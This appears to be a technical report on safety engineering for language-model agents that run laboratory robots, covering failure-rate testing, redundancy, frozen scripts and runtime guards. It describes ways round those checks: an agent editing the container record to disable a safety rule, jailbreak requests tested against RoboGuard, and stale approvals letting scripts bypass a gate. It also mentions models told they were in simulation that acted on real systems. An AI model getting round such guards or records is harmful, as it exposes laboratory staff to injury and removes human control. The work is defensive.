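Performance levels limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Engineers can calculate whether a switch meets that limit from the known failure rates of its parts. A language model has no parts with known rates of wrong answers, so engineers can only check whether it meets the limit by testing it.

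The bound of 3/T assumes that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). If a test runs for T hours without a failure, any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely is hard to believe. The bound is the rate at which e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = 2.996, or λ ≈ 3/T.

The example cell's door stop is graded level d, which requires λ to be below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing this on one cell would take about three million hours, or roughly 340 years, without a dangerous failure. If one dangerous failure occurred, the test would have to run for about 540 years. Even level a, the lowest grade, would take three and a half years without a failure.

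A thousand copies of the model running in parallel would finish three million hours of testing in 125 days. A tester can also skip the idle time between queries. Suppose the example cell queries the model six times a day to check whether a waste command is safe. One dangerous failure in a million hours then corresponds to one wrong answer in 250,000, and demonstrating that rate takes 750,000 correct answers in a row. A single copy that takes two seconds per answer would finish these in 17 days.

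So 340 years is less of an obstacle than it sounds. It is harder to find 750,000 questions that resemble those the model will receive from the cell. Testing the model 7,500 times on each of the same hundred situations would reveal a lot about those hundred but almost nothing about a new one. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition states that any statistical limit on an AI system's errors assumes that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in operation.

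A small mismatch between the test questions and the real ones can invalidate the result. Suppose 1% of the real questions involve something that never came up in the test, such as a bottle with a nickname on its label, and the model gets one in a hundred of those wrong. It then gives one wrong answer in 10,000 overall, which is 25 times the permitted rate, even though the test found no errors. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they really occur, but this helps only with events that somebody has thought of.

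The model also has to stay the same, because the 750,000 answers are evidence about one version, with one prompt, one set of tools and one camera. When the supplier replaces the model, the count restarts at zero unless someone can show that the change makes no difference. TR 5469 assumes that an AI system at levels A to C has finished learning before it goes into operation, because a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

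### Why a second model may not help

Engineers often reach a low failure rate by combining two less reliable channels, like the two contacts on the example cell's door. If two models each wrongly approve a waste command once in a thousand times, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve the same command once in a million times.

That calculation depends almost entirely on the two models' errors being independent. If the models share just a tenth of their errors, they will be wrong together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent.

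Language models are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models. The multi-sensor benchmark described earlier is consistent with this. All five models were poor at recognizing hazards from combined readings, so a vote among them would have missed most of those cases too.

Unrelated models can also make the same mistake if they receive the same wrong information. If the inventory lists a container of acid as empty, two excellent models will both approve pouring bleach into it.

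Conventional programs written independently can also fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, probably because some cases were harder to get right.

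TR 5469 accepts redundancy for AI but calls for diversity with it, such as different development teams, training data, sensors and types of AI technology. Under the report, the designer has to demonstrate that the redundant systems don't share causes of failure. It also warns that comparing systems trained on the same data is a weak way of checking them. For the waste container, a language model and a conductivity sensor would make a better pair than two language models, because the sensor measures the liquid and doesn't depend on what someone typed into the inventory.

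### Do engineers hold ordinary software to this standard?

The premise that only testing can justify a limit is the easiest to challenge, because manufacturers don't run a safety controller's software for 340 years before selling it. Software faults come from design, not wear, and standards address them through evidence about how the software was developed: written requirements, coding rules, independent review, and tests that trace back to each requirement. If that evidence is enough for a controller, requiring millions of hours of testing for a model looks like a double standard.

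The objection is partly right, because process evidence can justify trust in software without a measured failure rate. TR 5469 describes this kind of evidence for systems that learn from data. Developers start from the hazard analysis and check that every hazardous scenario has test data, that the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, that they are numerous and diverse enough, and that the results stay stable when the input changes slightly.

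A laboratory could do this for a small network that detects hands in the enclosure. It could collect images of bare hands, gloved hands, sleeves and reflections in the glass, train the network on some of them, and keep the rest for testing. The network might well reach Class II.

Most of the process evidence doesn't exist for a general-purpose language model. Nobody can identify where a trained model implements the rule on acid and bleach, as a programmer could by pointing to lines of code. Engineers can test conventional safety measures separately, but training a model on extra data to prevent one kind of mistake can change how it handles another. The model's developer also didn't prepare the training data with this cell's hazards in mind.

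Driver rule R1, which makes the driver reject any incompatible liquid, needs perhaps a page of code. A reviewer can read all of it and a tester can try every pair of liquids, so the only failure rate anyone needs in order to trust it is that of the computer it runs on. Engineers accept ordinary software because they can inspect it. The double standard is therefore smaller than it looks, because they can't inspect a language model in the same way.

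### Hazards that no sensor covers

A language model may detect problems that no certified device is designed to find. A door switch detects an open door, but not broken glass, a cracked bottle or a technician without goggles. *Model Hardware Standard*, the technology company noze's review of recent trials with laboratory agents, gives an example from Tetsuwan Scientific of a problem that few laboratories would have a dedicated sensor for. A camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm, and the system sent a message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge.

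Refusing to use a language model as a monitor because nobody can certify it would make the robot cell more dangerous. Even a model that notices broken glass only half of the time makes the cell safer than having no monitor. This justifies adding a model to the existing safeguards, but not removing any of them. If the laboratory relies on that model in place of a screen that kept glass away from the technician's hands, the cell becomes more dangerous.

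A middle position is to give the model a small, capped amount of credit. There is a precedent in IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard. It lets designers assume that an ordinary control system, built without safety-grade methods, reduces a risk by a factor of up to ten, provided that the system is independent of whatever caused the problem. For a monitoring model, a factor of ten means missing no more than one dangerous situation in ten. A test with about 30 representative situations and no misses would support that claim, and any laboratory could run one.

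Capped credit seems defensible for a separate monitor tested on situations from the laboratory's own hazard analysis. It makes no sense when the agent that issued the command also checks it, because the check would share all of the agent's misunderstandings. Not all models with published results would qualify, since GPT-4o, for example, stopped in fewer than half of LABSHIELD's level 2 tasks. Newer models may do much better, but showing that the test situations are representative is as hard for 30 situations as for 750,000, even if 30 are easier to collect.

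### Reducing risk without receiving credit

Most of these difficulties disappear if the designer lets the model reduce risk but leaves that reduction out of the risk calculation. The cell then has to be acceptably safe even if the model never catches a hazard. A note on usage level C in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes the same arrangement, in which AI techniques clearly provide additional risk reduction and their failure "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk".

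In the formula for annual injuries, A = N × h × e × g × s, the factor e is the share of dangerous situations in which the model commands something unsafe. The earlier example used 0.3 for e, which gave 0.015 injuries a year. If the model gets no credit for avoiding unsafe commands, e becomes 1 and the result rises to 0.05, or one injury every 20 years instead of every 67. To get back to 67 years, the other safeguards could miss only 3 unsafe commands in 1,000 instead of 10.

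If the model is given no credit as a safety measure, a laboratory with an excellent model has to buy the same guards as one with a poor model, which can be expensive. However, nobody has to prove how good the model is, and the risk estimate doesn't depend on a benchmark that may not match the robot cell.

Even when a model gets no credit as a safety measure, the designer still has to include in the assessment the ways it can make things worse. An agent can create dangerous situations itself, for instance by draining acid into a clean container, which raises h. It can also place more demands on a safety function, because each false alarm makes the technician open the door again, and a mechanical switch wears out sooner the more often it operates.

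A driver that enforces R1 relies on the record of what each container has received, so access rights to that record matter as well. If the agent can edit the record, it can disable the rule by logging a clean container that nobody has installed. The designer can then no longer claim that the agent has no influence on the safety measure, however well the rule is coded.

Even if a laboratory gives the model no credit in its risk calculation, its staff can easily come to rely on the model. If the model has warned about every open bottle for six months, the technician may stop looking for them. A laboratory can check for this by switching the warnings off for a day, under supervision, and counting how many open bottles people notice for themselves.

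### Letting the model write a script and then freezing it

Another way around the problem is to use the model only before operation. The model writes a script, people review and test it, and the laboratory freezes it so the same version runs every time. The best documented example comes from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers.

QuEra's computers control atoms with lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. Feedback electronics hold, or "lock", each laser there, but a blocked beam, vibration or electrical noise can break the lock. The laser may then settle at a wrong frequency where it is just as stable, so it looks locked but is useless. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an expert took 5 to 10 minutes to return the laser to the right frequency, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night.

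Four specialists first wrote a recovery script by hand. noze reports that the script succeeded in 58% of attempts and took about 150 seconds per attempt. The team then gave the task to Claude on a dedicated test laser. Claude operated the laser through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that Anthropic is developing so that agents can operate physical devices. One instance of Claude proposed a change, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to try next.

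After hundreds of rounds overnight, the fixed list of steps became a decision tree. The script reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and chooses a matching recovery. It reports success only if the laser is locked and a separate measurement confirms the right wavelength. According to QuEra (2026), engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. More than once, the laser expert stopped Claude from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong.

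QuEra then ran the script with no agent involved. The script had no information about which of seven kinds of disturbance it faced. Over 100 trials of each kind, it relocked the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%). Easy cases took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds, and the hardest took about 10 to 14. All five failures came from one condition of the test rig, and the script correctly reported each failure.

### What 695 out of 700 establishes

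The result is good evidence that this version of the script works on this laser for these seven kinds of disturbance. The five failures in 700 trials had a common cause, so they were not independent. If they had been, the failure rate would be below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The rate in daily use will depend on how often the rig condition that caused them occurs. The testers also chose to run 100 trials of each kind, so the average will be different if the hardest kind makes up most of the real disturbances.

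For safety, the more relevant result is that the script never wrongly claimed success in 700 trials. The 3/n bound puts the rate of such false claims below about 1 in 230, which is useful to know but still far from the rates that safety functions need. A door stop that worked 99.3% of the time would fail about once in 140 openings, or every 70 days if a technician opened the door twice a day.

Relocking a laser is not a safety function, because when it fails, the computer stops and an engineer has to come in. QuEra relies on limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface that work independently of the model, so the pilot's safety didn't depend on the 99.3%.

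The test also provides little evidence of how the script would handle a disturbance outside the seven kinds it covered. According to noze, the test used the same randomised set of disturbances as the development runs. If so, it measured how well the script handles the faults it was built for. During the pilot, the laser also lost its lock on its own 43 times in a working laboratory where people walked past, and the system recovered every time. These cases are more realistic than the test's, but there are fewer of them. Even if the script had been the same throughout, 43 successes would only show that the failure rate is below about 7%.

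The results come from a test laser, and QuEra plans to move the script to its live machines next. Those machines may have different optics, wiring and nearby sources of vibration, so the results of the 700 trials apply to them only to the extent that they resemble the test laser. Tuning the lock, a separate task in the same pilot, still involves Claude, and the 99.3% figure does not apply to it.

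### What freezing solves and what it leaves open

A frozen script, written by a language model and then left unchanged, avoids two of the objections to using the model in operation. The script stays the same when the supplier updates the model, so test results accumulate. It is also ordinary software, which people can read, test branch by branch and correct. The model's error rate no longer matters in itself, because reviewers judge the code. If Claude wrote the code for R1, the laboratory could test it as it would test code written by a person.

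Safety rules written by a language model still need thorough human review, but nobody will read every path through a large decision tree. A tree with 20 yes-or-no conditions can have up to about a million paths. A model that writes both the code and its tests may also make the same error in both. For example, if it fails to classify "stop solution" as an acid, its rule will allow bleach to be added to the solution, and its test will pass. A person should therefore write the requirements and at least the tests for dangerous cases.

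A laboratory that freezes a script also needs to record the driver versions, the saved arm positions and the list of liquids, because a change in any of them can make a tested script dangerous. A script that calls a model for advice when an unknown error occurs is not frozen, because the model would be back in control in those unusual cases.

Whether the method is worthwhile depends on how often the experiment will be repeated. If the example cell runs the same assay 300 times a year, two days of review and testing add little to the total work. But laboratories most want an agent for experiments that a scientist wants to try once, and for those, review and testing may take longer than the experiment.

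A frozen script also gives up the ability to notice unexpected hazards, which made a model attractive as a monitor. It will carry a plate past broken glass if no sensor reports the glass. A laboratory can recover some of that ability by letting a model watch the cameras while the script runs, with permission only to request a stop. The model would still not count as a safety measure, and the designer would still have to plan a safe stop for every point in the script.

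## What can check or stop a command before it does harm?

If the designer does not count the model as a safety measure, something else in the cell has to catch its bad commands. A runtime guard is a check outside the model that passes, changes or blocks a command during operation. For example, driver rule R1 rejects a command to add bleach to a waste container that has received acid.

A guard can sit at several points between the model and the motors. The table starts with the point furthest from the motors.

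| Guard | What it checks | Information it uses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check | The whole plan, before anything moves | The plan, and a map or inventory | Later changes, and errors in carrying out the plan |
| Command check | Each command, before the driver sends it | The command's name and values, and the recorded state of the cell | Errors in the record, and the path between two positions |
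| Motion filter | Each small movement, many times a second | Positions, speeds and distances | What the containers hold |
| Hardware interlock | Power to a motor, heater or valve | One physical signal, such as a door contact | Everything except that signal |

A plan check can catch steps in a procedure that would together mix acid and bleach, but it can't help when someone reaches into the enclosure halfway through. An interlock can handle that case by cutting the arm's power in a fraction of a second. It can't replace the plan check, because it has no information about the chemicals.

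### Checking the plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks the plans of a wheeled robot that moves through offices. The designer writes a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". A separate language model, which does not receive the user's request, uses these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to write formal rules about particular places and objects. For example, the robot must never drive to person 1 and must leave any doorway it enters. A conventional program then tests the planned steps against the formal rules.

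People can get around the refusals that developers train into language models, so the tests of RoboGuard used requests written to do that. The tests included 70 harmful requests, each tried in three kinds of simulated surroundings. Without RoboGuard, 92.3% led to an unsafe plan that the robot would have carried out. With it, 2.3% did (about 5 in 210), rising to 5.2% in the hardest test. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, but 35 trials are too few to show that its failure rate is below about 9%.

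RoboGuard compares the plan with the formal rules exactly, but a language model writes those rules. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of unsafe plans in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The rules also depend on the map. In one trial, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule against the collision until the robot's sensors had added the person to the map. That was soon enough for a slow robot crossing a room. In the example cell, a bottle missing from the inventory would also have no rule, and nothing would add the bottle to the inventory later.

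### Checking each command

*LabEvolver* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether each command is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment and is physically possible. For instance, the gate blocks an attempt to pick up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. It then sends the agent a record of the violation so that the agent can plan again.

In *PUDA* (2026), the agent can combine named commands and choose their values, but only driver functions that people have reviewed can move the hardware. The agent can't rewrite device code during an experiment. A person can also set the system to wait for approval before it heats a reactor or uses up a sample. The Model Hardware Standard, which Claude used in QuEra's laser pilot, also places safety limits in the drivers. RABIT, a tool for laboratory robot arms, checks commands against rules.

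These systems limit what the agent can express. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead lets the agent write new code and checks what the code would do. A wrong setting can damage the equipment, which holds single charged atoms in an electric field and controls them with lasers. The agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, writes a script and submits it to a gate that uses no language model. The gate runs the script in a simulator, lists every operation the script would perform, and compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the limits an operator has set for that device. If all of them are within the limits, the gate issues a token, a permission tied to the exact contents of that one call. Sensitive actions need a token from a person.

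The team tested the gate with 1,932 scripts. It approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts, so the false rejection rate for scripts of this kind is below about 0.5%. It also rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including those whose values built up gradually over a loop.

QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by one of the laboratories involved, puts it more broadly and says that the gate blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. This is true only if "unsafe" means what the gate was built to check. Wang and colleagues list several ways for a harmful script to pass:

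- The operator has set a wrong limit, or none for the total power of several lasers on one beam.
- The script uses a device that the operator never declared. The system's description has the gate block such scripts, but the list of limits drawn up after the tests has them passing.
- The gate approved the script earlier, and the operator has since tightened the limits without deleting the stored approval.
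- The simulator does not reproduce some feature of the real device.

The gate is also unsuited to scripts whose later steps depend on a measurement. The simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so the gate checks only one of the possible branches. It rejects scripts in which it detects such branching. That restriction didn't affect the team's calibrations, but it would affect the example cell, where "add more acid if the absorbance is still rising" is an ordinary instruction.

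Wang and colleagues chose not to have their gate check whether an experiment makes sense. In the example cell, such a gate would check that every volume fits in its well and every temperature is below 95 °C, but it would allow bleach to be added to acid unless somebody had entered a limit against that combination.

### Turning written rules into monitors

Laboratories already have rules about combinations, but most of them are sentences in manuals and on safety data sheets. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to translate such sentences into a form that a program can check. Their example happens to be the hazard in the example cell. The rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", written about hydrochloric acid, becomes six entries:

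- Type: chemical incompatibility
- Substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- Actions: pour, transfer, mix
- Condition: the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance
- Severity: high
- Response: block

A conventional program turns each entry into a monitor. It uses the type to select a ready-made check from a library, the substances and condition to configure the check, and the list of actions to determine when the check runs. The program rejects an entry if it can't find the substance in its register or has no check of the right type. While the robot moves, only the monitors run, not the language model, and each monitor can pass, change or block an action.

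To train and test the translator, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory manuals, 62 from hazard statements in the chemical database PubChem, 50 written by experts for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Rewording them produced 812 examples of 15 types. Five people with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed every example, and at least three had to agree.

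One set of tests used rules from a source left out of the translator's training. The best version, which combined a fine-tuned model with fixed rules for recognising chemical names, was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule applies to, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100. But it reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of the rules. Some of the others were equivalent, since "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" mean the same thing, but a monitor that used a limit of 80 instead of 60 would be wrong.

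Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of simulated runs with a translator that had not been fine-tuned, and in 23.8% with the best translator. The robots had monitors in both cases, so the difference does not show the effect of adding monitors. Simple pattern matching, with no language model, gave 34.2%, about ten percentage points higher than the best translator.

In a separate test that did include a case without monitors, Yang and colleagues replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe and 30 safe.

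| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios stopped (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 |
| Rules labelled by people | 54 | 4 |

The scoring credits seven catches in the row without monitors, so it does not purely count what the monitors did. The other rows are more useful for comparison. Adding the fixed rules for chemical names to the fine-tuned model caught no further scenarios here. Even with rules labelled by people, the monitors missed 16 unsafe scenarios because the library had no suitable checks for them, such as one to track reactions that give off heat.

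The monitors also ran with a learned robot controller in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory, where they intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps. Success at heating a liquid rose from 33.3% to 46.7%, but results varied by about ten percentage points between repeats, so part of the gain may be chance. In a pouring test designed to provoke errors, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. Limits on position and speed accounted for most of the drop, cutting violations to 0.9 without the chemical checks. Yang and colleagues counted violations with the same kind of compiled monitors, so the count probably also omits hazards that have no check.

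None of this involved a real robot or real chemicals. The exact contents of every container are known in the simulator, but not in the example cell.

### Slowing a movement before it reaches a limit

Command checks deal with named steps, but the arm can hit something between the start and end of a permitted step. A motion filter checks the movement itself. The best-understood kind uses a control barrier function, a formula *h* for the safety margin that remains. The margin is positive while the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter lets the margin shrink only at a limited rate:

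dh/dt ≥ −γh

The gain γ sets how fast the margin *h* may shrink. The permitted rate falls as *h* gets smaller, and at *h* = 0 the margin may not shrink at all, so a system that starts on the safe side stays there.

Suppose the arm's tool is 0.12 m from a sheet of glass and must stay at least 0.02 m away, so *h* = 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 m. Moving towards the glass at speed *v* shrinks the margin by *v* metres every second, so dh/dt = −v. With a gain of 2 per second, the condition is:

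−v ≥ −2 × 0.10, so v ≤ 0.2 m/s

If the model commands 0.5 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. It outputs the permitted movement closest to the commanded one, so any movement along the glass stays the same. At a distance of 0.07 m, the limit falls to 0.1 m/s. If the model keeps commanding 0.5 m/s, the distance after *t* seconds is 0.02 + 0.10e^(−2t) metres. The distance is 0.034 m after one second and never reaches 0.02 m.

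*Safe-SDL* gives the general version. It writes the change in the laboratory's state as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where *x* is the state, *u* is the command, *f* describes what happens without a command, and *g* describes the command's effect. The filter then picks the *u* with the smallest squared difference from the AI's command that satisfies the condition for every margin at once.

The guarantee holds only if the arm can brake as hard as the formula requires. The filter in the example starts to slow an arm moving at 0.5 m/s when it is 27 cm from the glass. The arm then has to brake at 1 m/s², which is gentler than the roughly 1.7 m/s² needed for the protective stop described earlier. With a gain of 10, the arm could keep its full speed until it was 7 cm away, but it would then have to brake at 5 m/s². It might not be able to brake that hard, and if it did, any open liquid it carried would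 probably spill.

The formula also works only if the distance is correct. If someone has moved the glass 3 cm closer without updating the software, the arm will touch it when the recorded distance is still 3 cm, though the filter will have slowed the arm to 0.02 m/s by then. People are harder to protect because they move. If a hand with the same 10 cm margin approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm would have to retreat at 1.4 m/s to satisfy the condition. An arm limited to 0.5 m/s can't do that, so the cell still needs its door switch.

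The same filter does not distinguish acid from bleach, because it uses distances and speeds, which are identical for a plate of either. An engineer could also write a margin for the waste container, such as *h* = −V_acid × V_bleach, but it would be zero in every permitted state and so give no early warning. If the container holds acid, the filter's condition forbids any flow of bleach, which R1 achieves with a simple comparison of the same records. If the container is empty, the condition would let both liquids start flowing together, because the product of the two volumes isn't yet changing at that instant.

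### Treating a command as a transaction

A laboratory also sends separate commands that take time to finish, and the state can change in the meantime. *Safe-SDL* proposes to handle them like transactions in a database, where a bank transfer either goes through completely or leaves both accounts unchanged. The name of its protocol, CRUTD, comes from its first five steps. For a command to drain bleach, they would work like this:

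1. Create: the agent requests the transfer, and the system logs the request and the reasons for it.
2. Read: the system reserves the liquid handler and the waste container, and records the current readings of the sensors.
3. Undergo: a digital twin, which is a simulation of this particular installation kept matched to its current state, runs the transfer.
4. Test: a program compares the simulated result, and every state on the way to it, with the limits of the operating domain.
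5. Do: the liquid handler pumps the bleach, and stops if the readings depart too far from the prediction.

The system then confirms that the actual state matches the intended one and releases the equipment. If any step fails, the system aborts and logs the failure. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) uses part of this design in a system called VERID. VERID's digital twin contains limits on volume, clearance and stirring speed, as well as a table of incompatible chemicals.

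*Safe-SDL* combines control barrier functions with a proposed transaction protocol, but its proof covers only the barrier functions. That proof is standard in control theory and assumes a correct model of the equipment and a correct measurement of its state. The protocol is supported only by examples and descriptions of related systems. In one example, an AI planner plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The example illustrates how the steps should work together but does not measure how often they would fail.

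The comparison with databases also has limits, because a bank can reverse a half-finished transfer but a lab can't undo mixing bleach with acid. For any step that mixes, heats or spills something, the designer has to decide in advance what state to leave the cell in after an abort. Reserving the waste container keeps other agents from using it, but the technician can still swap it.

A wrong inventory record could cause physical harm on its own, although *Safe-SDL* argues that any single failure would first have to get through several independent layers. The system reads the record in step 2, uses it to simulate the transfer in step 3 and tests the result in step 4. If the record wrongly listed a container of acid as empty, all three steps would treat it as empty.

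### Interlocks and missing connections

A hardware interlock prevents an action unless a physical condition holds. The door switch is one, and a thermal cut-out that disconnects the heating element at 100 °C could be another. Neither depends on the model, the inventory or the network. Engineers can calculate their reliability as a performance level, which they cannot do for most of the guards above.

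Some protective devices work without electricity. *Safe-SDL* recommends rupture disks and relief valves for pressure vessels because they open at a set pressure even if the whole control system has failed.

An interlock reacts to a single quantity, so it allows anything that keeps that quantity within its limit. A cut-out set at 100 °C would not stop a heater at 90 °C from boiling ethanol. A chlorine sensor could close the valves to the waste container and turn up the extraction, but only after some gas had formed.

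Giving the agent no access to a dangerous device is safer still. Wang and colleagues did this in two ways. The gate rejects any script that operates the valve and high-voltage line of their oxygen supply. The oven that produces the atoms runs on a separate power supply to which the agent has no interface, so no error in the gate's settings can switch it on. In the example cell, the technician could disinfect plates by hand and keep the bleach out of the liquid handler. This would take a few minutes a day and remove the hazard that R1 was written to control.

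### Watching the room

All these guards respond to a command or a particular signal. Cameras can also detect events that no command caused, such as a person collapsing near a mobile robot. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a camera system built for a University of Liverpool laboratory with three mobile robots. Ordinary cameras record people, infrared cameras measure temperatures, and a vision-language model answers questions about the images. If someone isn't wearing a lab coat, the system freezes the robots and plays a spoken warning. If the person still has no coat on after ten minutes, it messages staff.

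The team tested it on recordings from the laboratory. With the best model and set of questions, it was right about lab coats in 97.5% of cases and about possible accidents in 97%. The wording of the questions mattered a lot. When the same model had to give a single yes or no, it was right about lab coats only 74% of the time.

The queries took about 2 to 13 seconds, which is fast enough to call for help but far too slow to stop an arm. Even a highly accurate system can make many errors if it runs all day. The best lab coat query took 3.65 seconds, so it could run about 7,900 times in eight hours. If 2.5% of the answers were wrong, that would be nearly 200 errors a day. Many would come in clusters because successive pictures look alike, and some would be failures to notice a missing coat rather than false alarms. Still, the system would need to detect the same problem in several pictures before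 freezing anything.

Chemist Eye did much worse when it had to decide where the robots should go after an accident or fire. When the models chose from the whole map, they mostly succeeded in one to six of every ten attempts, and sometimes sent a robot towards the fire. The reported 95% success rate is for the better model in each test, after ordinary software had removed every unsafe position from the list, so most of the safety came from that software. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that Chemist Eye is promising for alerting people but not yet ready for full use as a safety system.

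### Missing rules and wrong records

A guard depends on correct, complete rules and accurate information about the current state. The LabGuard scenarios give a rough idea of how much the rules matter. The fine-tuned model's monitors missed 29 of the 70 unsafe scenarios, 16 because no check existed for the hazard and 13 because of errors in translating the rules. No misses came from a wrong record of the state, because the scripts supplied it. A real cell would also have misses from wrong records.

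Adding guards doesn't help much if they all use the same record, for the same reason that a second model may not help. A scale under the waste container would give R1 a separate source of information. The scale can't identify a liquid, but R1 could reject every liquid until the weight matched that of an empty container. This would catch a half-full container that a technician had scanned in as clean, but it might miss a residue of a few drops.

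### What false stops cost

The LabGuard monitors also stopped 7 of the 30 safe scenarios when they used the fine-tuned model's rules, and 4 when they used the rules labelled by people. These scenarios were written to test the monitors, so the rate of false stops is probably lower in routine work. The trapped-ion gate had no false rejections in 631 scripts, but it compares numbers with fixed limits, which is easier than applying a rule from a manual.

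False stops add up when a cell has several guards. If four guards each independently and wrongly stop 1% of steps, together they wrongly stop 3.9%. At 300 steps a day, that is almost 12 false stops a day.

The harm from a false stop depends on which check causes it. If a plan check rejects a good plan, nothing has moved yet, and the scientist loses a few minutes. A command check or an interlock can stop the cell with a plate on the heater or in the gripper, as can a needless stop by the agent. A motion filter can make a task impossible. For example, a 2 cm minimum gap would keep a pipette tip from entering a well. The integrator then has to relax the limit for the last part of the movement, where a collision is most likely.

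Delays also tempt people to work around a guard. Wang and colleagues store approvals because simulating every script again after each change of limits would take too long during routine tuning. They have also left open a separate path by which a file the agent has written can run before review, to keep the agent efficient, but they plan to close it. Until then, the gate's record of 631 correct approvals applies only to scripts that go through it.

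## What can simulation show before real equipment moves?

Testing a guard means attempting the action it should block. If driver rule R1 has a bug, a test with real bleach and acid will produce chlorine. It is safer to start in simulation, where a failure harms nothing, and add real equipment step by step.

### The test ladder

The table shows six rungs of a test ladder for the example cell.

| Rung | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
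|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The commands | Steps in the wrong order, overfilled wells, bleach sent after acid | Anything particular to this cell |
| Digital twin | The commands, the measured layout and the current records | A path that runs through the heater's new position | Objects and liquids missing from the records |
| Real controller with simulated equipment | The commands, drivers and arm controller | Wrong units, skipped commands, late replies | Slips, drips and bent parts |
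| Cheap physical testbed | Movement and contact, with inexpensive arms and mock instruments | Dropped plates, a held bottle that hits a shelf | Errors that depend on the production arm's precision and force |
| Production cell with harmless materials | Everything except the chemicals | Wrong volumes, dripping tips, slow stops, mistakes in refilling | Fumes, heat from reactions, corrosion |
| Full operation | Everything | Reactions, wear and drift | Events too rare to have happened yet |

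Simulation allows far more test runs than real equipment does. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) describes software for building digital twins of chemistry laboratories, which can simulate 4,096 copies of a simple scene at once on a graphics processor. It models robot movement, powders, liquids, heat transfer, basic reaction kinetics and the functions of instruments. Cameras locate the objects in the real laboratory so that the software can put their simulated copies in the same places. But when users scan in a new object, they have to enter its mass and friction by hand. If the friction is wrong, the twin may show a firm grip on a bottle that would slip in reality.

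On the fifth rung, a technician could fill the acid bottle with yellow water and the bleach bottle with blue water. Green liquid in the waste container would show that the two had mixed, even if the software had not recorded it.

When a fault appears at a late stage of testing, the laboratory should add a test for it at the earliest stage that can reproduce it. The laboratory can then run that test overnight on every later version of the model or driver.

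In 2026, Anthropic reported that models told they were in a simulation had acted on real systems because of a misconfiguration. A laboratory should therefore use hardware, such as a switch that disconnects the motors, to separate test mode from live operation, rather than rely on a line in the prompt.

### RABIT: rules, cardboard and a real laboratory

RABIT, the command checker for laboratory robot arms, went through three of these stages. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues developed it with the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, and describe the work in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024). People wrote the laboratory's scripts, and in some cases an instrument's glass door broke because a programmer forgot the line that opens it. A language model can make the same programming errors.

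The team drew its rules from three months of recorded robot commands, checks already in the laboratory's scripts, and the laboratory's researchers. If a pattern in the recordings conflicted with the researchers' safety criteria, the team followed the criteria. This produced 11 general rules, such as one that forbids an arm from entering a device whose door is closed, and four that apply only to the Hein Lab. One of those four allows a container into the centrifuge only if a red dot on the machine faces north.

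RABIT treats each rule as a condition on the state of the devices. For example, an arm may pick up a vial only if its gripper is empty, and afterwards the gripper should be holding something. RABIT intercepts each command and stops the experiment if the command's condition is not met. If the command moves an arm, a simulator can check the path for collisions. RABIT then sends the command, reads the state of the devices and raises an alarm if that state differs from what was expected.

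The arm's own simulator was accurate but contained no other instruments, so the team added each instrument as a simple box. They built the physical testbed from two educational robot arms, cardboard mock-ups and toy devices. This let them test cases the simulator could not represent, such as two arms working together or a held vial hitting something. The last stage was the real laboratory.

The team first broke every rule on purpose, and RABIT detected every violation. This confirmed that they had programmed the rules correctly, but not that the rules were sufficient. A colleague then acted as a careless programmer and made 16 dangerous changes to working scripts. The table shows the main kinds of bug.

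| Bug | First result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The arm enters a device with a closed door, or the door closes on the arm | Caught | None needed |
| Two arms collide above a rack | Missed | Move one arm at a time, or put a virtual wall between them |
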